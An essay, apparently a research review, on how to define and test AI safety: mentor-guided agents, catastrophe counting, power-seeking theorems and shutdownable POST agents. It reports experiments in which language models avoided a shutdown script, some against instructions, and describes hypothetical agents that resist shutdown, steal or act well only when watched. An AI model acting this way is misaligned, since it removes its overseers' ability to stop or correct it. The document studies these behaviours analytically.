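A mentor who acts safely may still be a poor judge of others' plans. Cohen and colleagues note that a mentor may never try a dangerous sequence of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet fail to recognise the danger if an agent proposes it. This is a reason to let the mentor choose the action rather than only veto the agent's choices.

An agent without a mentor may still have the option of doing nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that follows a policy it learned earlier but abstains when an input looks too unfamiliar. Its average regret tends to zero if the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. This approach requires that abstaining be safe, but a surgeon, for example, can't safely stop halfway through an operation.

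It is reasonable to assume that the agent knows a learnable class containing the mentor's policy when that policy is a rule about wind speed, but nobody has such a class for a doctor's judgement. Even with a suitable class, the computation can be infeasible. The algorithm for random inputs may need up to (41/ε)^d candidate policies, where d is the VC dimension and ε is the approximation accuracy. With d = 10 and ε = 0.0001, that is about 10⁵⁶ policies. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm in the extension is not ready for practical use.

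The agent must also be able to tell how similar two situations are. It doesn't need to know L, but the proof assumes the agent measures distances perfectly. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on X-rays. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm are not similar in the relevant sense, although they would count as similar if compared only by size.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, show how asking for help can go wrong. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the far right, then moved the coin and let the agent ask an expert for help. When the agent asked only if it was uncertain about its next move, it usually ran past the coin and didn't ask until it reached the right-hand wall. Asking at random moments worked significantly better. Methods that looked for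 unusual images, or unusual activity inside the agent's network, did about as well as asking at random. The network seems not to have represented the coin at all, so a misplaced coin didn't register as unusual.

The problem extends beyond one game. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) used 19 simulated environments to compare 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert. Each method's score was its reward minus a penalty for using the expert's help. No method was consistently best, and all scored far below the best possible policies.

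### What an experiment can observe

An evaluator can see whether a catastrophe happened, but not how likely it was. If she watches 3,000 rounds without one, and the risk is the same in each round, she can be about 95% confident that the risk per round is below 0.001. But at a risk of 0.001, the chance of getting through the next 1,000 rounds without a catastrophe is only about 37%. To be equally confident that this chance is at least 99%, she would need to see about 300,000 rounds without a catastrophe. She can run that many in a simulation, where she may also know the true risks, but the simulation may leave out whatever makes the real task dangerous.

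Cautious behaviour is easier to observe. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks, such as transferring money or unlocking a door, that had ambiguous instructions and potentially serious consequences. Another language model rated the results for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Giving models the option to quit raised their safety ratings by an average of 0.17. Telling them they must quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information raised safety ratings by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Under this instruction, Llama 3.1 8B never quit, while Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks and its safety rating rose from 1.0 to 2.2.

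Bonagiri and colleagues infer that the models mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. That is plausible, but most of the models already had helpfulness ratings of about 1 or lower, so quitting could not lower them much. All of the tasks were also chosen to be risky, so the experiment doesn't show how often the models would quit safe ones. An average safety rating, like an average payoff, can also hide one disaster among many harmless results.

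An evaluator can get closer to the theory by having the mentor review a random sample of the agent's decisions and counting the disagreements. But to calculate the agent's chance of survival from that count, she has to know how dangerous each disagreement was. If an agent disagrees with a perfectly safe mentor 100 times and each disagreement carries a risk of 0.0001, it has a 99% chance of surviving. The same 100 disagreements would leave it with a 37% chance if each carried a risk of 0.01.

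## Whether a definition built around catastrophe can replace a general one

If irreversible outcomes matter most, researchers could build their standard around those outcomes alone, without settling what a goal is in general. Whether this would work depends on what they need the general definition for.

### Two ways to look for a definition

In 2021, the AI safety researcher Adam Shimi described two ways to make goal-directedness precise. Working forwards, researchers start from intuitions about clear cases, find a definition that fits them, and check whether the arguments about AI risk hold for systems that meet it. Working backwards, they start from those arguments and define goal-directedness as whatever property makes them hold.

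Shimi gave up on the backward approach after trying it on Steve Omohundro's arguments about convergent instrumental subgoals. Omohundro held that these subgoals help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would share them. One is self-improvement, since a chess program and a delivery robot could both use a faster processor. Another is becoming more rational. Shimi found that each argument relied on the same property, which was that a goal-directed system tries to get better at reaching its goal. The forward approach was already trying to define that property, so working backwards had added nothing.

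Daniel Kokotajlo, whose comment on an earlier post had prompted Shimi to write, worried that researchers who first test a definition against intuitions might reject one that works well in the risk arguments. He thought intuitions should guide the search but shouldn't be enough to rule out a definition. Shimi agreed that a definition can conflict with some intuitions if it works in the arguments.

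Richard Ngo doubted that the two approaches were distinct. Ngo argued that intuitions about people may leave out important ideas, and that a researcher who consults intuitions about superintelligent machines is already close to working backwards. Ngo also saw agency, like democracy, as a loose cluster of traits, and so did not expect to find a single fundamental property behind it. Ngo proposed working out what kind of thinking would make a system dangerous, finding the traits that add a lot to the danger but little to the system's abilities, and designing training that prevents some of them. Shimi conceded that the distinction between the approaches had not held up, and agreed with Ngo's view of concepts like agency. But Shimi still expected that finding a core concept and adapting it to AI risk would be more efficient, and thought nobody yet understood the dangerous traits well enough to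 design training around them.

Shimi's failure with Omohundro's arguments is unsurprising, since Omohundro meant them to cover every goal. A narrower purpose, such as keeping an off switch working, might need only a narrower property. But that property would still have to support conclusions about agents with unknown goals, predictions for untested situations, and comparisons between systems, as a general definition does.

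### Conclusions about unknown goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of Omohundro's claim for Markov decision processes, which are environments where the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state. Every state has a reward, and Turner and colleagues studied how the best policy depends on those rewards.

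Suppose the delivery robot must permanently shut down, park at the depot or park at the harbour, and only its long-run average reward matters. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these end states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so the robot should avoid it in the other four. With n alternatives to shutdown, the robot should avoid shutdown in n / (n + 1) of the assignments, which is 99% when n is 99.

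Turner and colleagues define "most" by taking any reward function, listing all the versions that result from swapping rewards between states, and counting how many favour each option. They define an agent's power in a state as, roughly, the best average reward it could get from there on, averaged over many reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a robot that has shut down for good has a power of 1/2, while one that can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

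The proof derives a danger from optimality without specifying the agent's goal. A rule against resisting shutdown can't replace optimality in that proof, because the rule doesn't explain why we should expect one kind of agent to resist rather than another.

But the theorem applies only to optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, where the agent always knows which state it is in. The shutdown result also requires an agent that gives distant rewards as much weight as immediate ones. If every state's reward comes from the same distribution, an agent that cares only about its next reward is no more likely to take the path with more options. And the result concerns where the agent ends up, so gaining power could still be a detour. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to extend to the imperfect policies that training produces, but haven't proved this. They also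 don't yet know when agents that seek power in their sense would take it away from others.

### How likely the dangerous goals are

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions. Some reward functions are therefore more likely than others, so a count of them is not a probability.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to connect the count to training. They considered every reward function for which the agent's behaviour was optimal in the states it visited during training. They then put the agent in a new state, where it could shut down or move to other states it had never seen. If it could reach n states that it could keep returning to, and gave enough weight to rewards in the distant future, it would avoid shutdown under n / (n + 1) of those reward functions.

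The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this treats all these reward functions as equally likely. Thorstad imagines someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes and comes across an unattended albino snake, a kind they have never seen. If every way of extending their past behaviour were equally likely, they would be no more likely to walk away than to steal the snake, and each further option, such as using it to scare children, would make walking away less likely. Real people and AI systems learn what theft is and apply that concept to new cases.

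This is a good reason to distrust any particular figure, such as 99%. But it doesn't show that training will carry over correctly, because systems also learn the wrong features, as the grid-walking model with its useless keys probably did.

In a companion paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help many agents, that they would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad also cares about fairness and other people's welfare, and so wouldn't rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it. In Turner and colleagues' model, such scruples would be part of the reward function. The disagreement is therefore about how likely training is to produce a reward function with strong enough scruples, which the theorems do not address.

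Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. We often can't rank an agent's options by power unless we know something about its goals. Suppose a robot can take one road to the depot and the harbour, or another to the market and the station. Both roads offer two destinations, so counting them doesn't help us predict which road it will take. But an option that let the agent bring about any outcome it liked would be at least as good as every other, whatever its goal. Tarsney concludes that the argument that agents will pursue power by default predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. The general theory is therefore most informative about the agents that a catastrophe-specific standard is meant to identify.

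### A thousand episodes without a catastrophe

A standard built around catastrophe seems easier to test, because the evaluator only has to run the agent and count catastrophes. Suppose she runs 1,000 episodes and sees none. If each episode independently has a probability p of catastrophe, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1,000, which is 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.003.

She can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3% per episode, as long as future episodes resemble the ones she ran.

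The agent's work after release may not resemble the 1,000 test episodes. Suppose the agent had both an opportunity to cause a catastrophe and something to gain by it in only 40 of them. For such episodes, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or about 7%. This is the relevant figure if all of the agent's work after release is like those 40 episodes.

To predict what will happen in other episodes, the evaluator needs to know why nothing went wrong. Three robots, for example, might each have worked beside a dam for 1,000 days without opening the floodgates. The first is too weak to turn the wheel. The second is strong enough, but left the gates shut even on days when opening them would have sped up its deliveries. The third is strong enough too, but never had anything to gain from opening them.

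All three robots have the same record. The first robot's record becomes worthless as evidence if an engineer gives the robot stronger arms, and the third's does if a flood would ever help it deliver parcels. Only the second robot's record supports some confidence in both cases, and even that robot may have behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.

The evaluator can tell these robots apart by measuring ability and effort separately, as in the block-stacking tests. In a simulation, she can instruct each robot to open the gates to see whether it can, then give it a reason to open them without instructing it to. She therefore still needs a general account of what the agent can do and what it is trying to do.

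Shutdown experiments raise the same problem. Thorstad describes one in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, they told the models that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown and answered further problems in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda later found that three leading models stopped resisting entirely when a strongly worded instruction also explained that they should comply by continuing to ask for the next problem.

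A model with the goal of surviving and a model with the goal of finishing its assigned task could avoid shutdown the same number of times, so the count alone doesn't distinguish them. They would behave differently if the task were already finished, or if the user had clearly said that shutdown took priority. The effect of clearer instructions suggests that most of these models avoided shutdown in order to finish the task.

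*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) treats an agent as not resisting shutdown if it eventually shuts down. By that definition, a robot that hid from its operators for a year and then switched itself off would not have resisted shutdown. The paper acknowledges this weakness and cites a stricter definition by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt that avoids it.

Counting catastrophes is also a poor way to compare systems. Suppose one system has a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe per episode and another has a risk ten times smaller. If an evaluator runs each for 1,000 episodes, about nine times in ten she will see no catastrophes from either. Even if she did see a difference, she wouldn't know whether the safer system was more careful or just less capable, so she couldn't predict which would be safer after an upgrade.

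### An agent with no preference about when it shuts down

A safety standard is easier to test if it concerns an agent's preferences rather than a rare event, because every choice the agent makes can provide evidence. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) is the best-developed example. It is close to what Ngo had in mind because it proposes training agents not to have one dangerous trait, a preference about when shutdown happens.

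Thornley uses "trajectory" for a possible life of the agent, and measures its length by the number of steps before shutdown. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". An agent that satisfies it prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, but has no preference between any two of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and has no preference if it chooses at random. A POST agent would choose at random between a short life with five deliveries and a long life with nine, and would still do so if the long life had 900. It therefore has preferential gaps of unlimited size, and its preferences are incomplete.

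Outside training, an agent can rarely be certain how long it will last. Suppose the delivery robot's operators want to shut it down, and it can resist at the cost of one delivery:

| Action | If shutdown comes after one step | If shutdown comes after two steps | Expected deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 delivery (90% likely) | 3 deliveries (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 deliveries (10% likely) | 2 deliveries (90% likely) | 1.8 |

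A robot that maximised expected deliveries would resist shutdown. Thornley proves that a POST agent would not, given some further conditions. The most important is that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. Someone with no favourite flavour of ice cream, for example, won't bribe the seller to rig the wheel that picks the flavour. Resisting would leave the robot with one delivery fewer however long it runs, and would only raise the chance of a long run, which it does not prefer to a short one. Thornley uses the term Neutrality for an agent's unwillingness to give anything up to change the probabilities of different lengths.

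Neutrality leaves many ordinary choices open. Suppose a trading agent can make $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later. The first option is better if shutdown comes early and the second is better if it comes late. To settle such cases, Thornley assumes that the agent satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms when choosing among lives of any one length. Thornley also assumes transitivity and a weak form of independence for choices that involve several lengths, and uses choices between simple gambles to put the utilities for different lengths on a common scale. If two options give some chance to exactly the same lengths, the agent then chooses X over Y whenever

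Σₗ uₗ(X) > Σₗ uₗ(Y),

where uₗ(X) is the expected utility of X given that the agent's life has length l. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length, which may depend on what it does. If the trading agent's utility is the number of dollars it makes, the quick dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the investment scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests.

Such an agent acts like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it will shut down. It gives no weight to the probabilities of shutting down at different times, so it doesn't need to believe this. Thornley also argues that a competent agent will never rule out running for a given length of time under one action while allowing for it under another. If so, the formula covers every choice the agent faces after training, and its preferences among its real options are complete.

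POST therefore doesn't replace the general theory. It removes one consideration from the agent's preferences and relies on the usual axioms for the rest.

### What the safety aim costs

Ignoring the chance of shutdown can make an agent reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing. If it is still running at the next step, it will earn another $100. It has a 99% chance of still running if it works and a 1% chance if it steals. The expected totals are $100 for working and $3 for stealing, but a neutral agent steals, because stealing earns an extra dollar whether or not the agent is shut down.

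Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down, since it doesn't resist, and retrain it to dislike theft. That works for a theft of $2, but if the agent's first bad choice is a catastrophe, such as releasing a dangerous virus, shutting it down afterwards would be too late. The agent can therefore fail a standard built around irreversible harm even if it never resists shutdown.

Thorstad compares a neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not they end up in jail, they will be richer if they don't pay. The dodger forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley answers that this reasoning goes wrong only for someone who prefers freedom to jail, and a POST agent has no such preference between a long life and a short one. This defends the agent's consistency, but it doesn't help a user who would benefit from the agent running longer. In Thorstad's example, an agent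 collects coins in a grid and can press a button to delay shutdown. A POST agent presses it only some of the time, however many more coins it could collect.

Neutrality also has gaps, because it rules out resisting shutdown only when the agent would have to give something up to resist. If the most convenient place for a factory is on top of the only off switch, a neutral agent may build it there. Thornley suggests having several off switches.

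The agent may also arrange in advance to resist shutdown only if it gets good news. For example, before learning whether a profitable opportunity is coming, an agent can build a helper that will prevent shutdown if one is. The helper raises the agent's expected earnings from $2.50 to about $3.33 if it has a long life and leaves them at $2 if it has a short one, so a neutral agent builds the helper if it is free. After hearing the news, the agent would no longer pay to resist shutdown. Thornley expects such arrangements to be costly enough in practice that agents will seldom make them. The example also shows that neutral agents violate the full independence axiom, so they are not expected-utility maximisers over all lotteries.

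Thorstad also questions whether all this is needed. A dog may want to eat something disgusting and still drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent that cares about what people want may treat an urgent request to shut down as evidence that carrying on would be harmful. How much performance is worth giving up for POST depends on how far developers can rely on agents to care about what people want.

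### Training agents to be neutral

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to train POST agents. The researchers give the agent the same task many times and reduce its reward whenever it repeats a length. Because the agent can't see its earlier choices, it does best by choosing lengths at random and then performing as well as it can within each one.

On coin-collecting grids they hadn't seen before, agents trained with this method collected 74% of the coin value available in runs as long as theirs, compared with 64% to 67% for agents with ordinary training. But this measure doesn't count coins an agent missed because its run was short, which is the loss Thorstad describes.

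In October 2026, an update to *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported that the order of the answer options had partly caused the earlier results with language models. The researchers reran the experiments on four open models, including Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b, with the options in random order. Each question let the model choose when it would shut down and how good its work would be. After POST training, the models split their choices between early and late shutdown far more evenly, and almost always chose the better work.

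A harder test was whether the models would accept lower scores to avoid an early shutdown. In one question, a model has a 65% chance of early shutdown and a 35% chance of late shutdown. Its legal summary will score 3 if shutdown is early and 9 if it is late. The model can spend time on a script that raises the chance of late shutdown to 75% but lowers both scores by 2. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would refuse it.

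Models with ordinary training accepted such offers in 86% to 98% of answers. POST training reduced this to between 66% and 93%, a fall of 5 to 20 percentage points. When the gain in expected score was small, the fall was 17 to 27 points, and Qwen3-14B went from 71% to 45%. Random noise alone would push a model's acceptance rate towards 50%, not below it. The models still refused most offers that would also have lowered their expected score. The training therefore seems to have changed what they chose, not just made them more erratic.

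Even so, a neutral agent would never have accepted these offers, and the trained models accepted most of them in the main test. The models were only answering questions about shutdown, so the results don't show how they would act if they could prevent it. Either the models have only partly learned POST, or they don't meet the other conditions in Thornley's proof, such as not paying to shift probability between outcomes they don't rank. An evaluator could find out which by offering them the same kind of deal in choices unrelated to shutdown.
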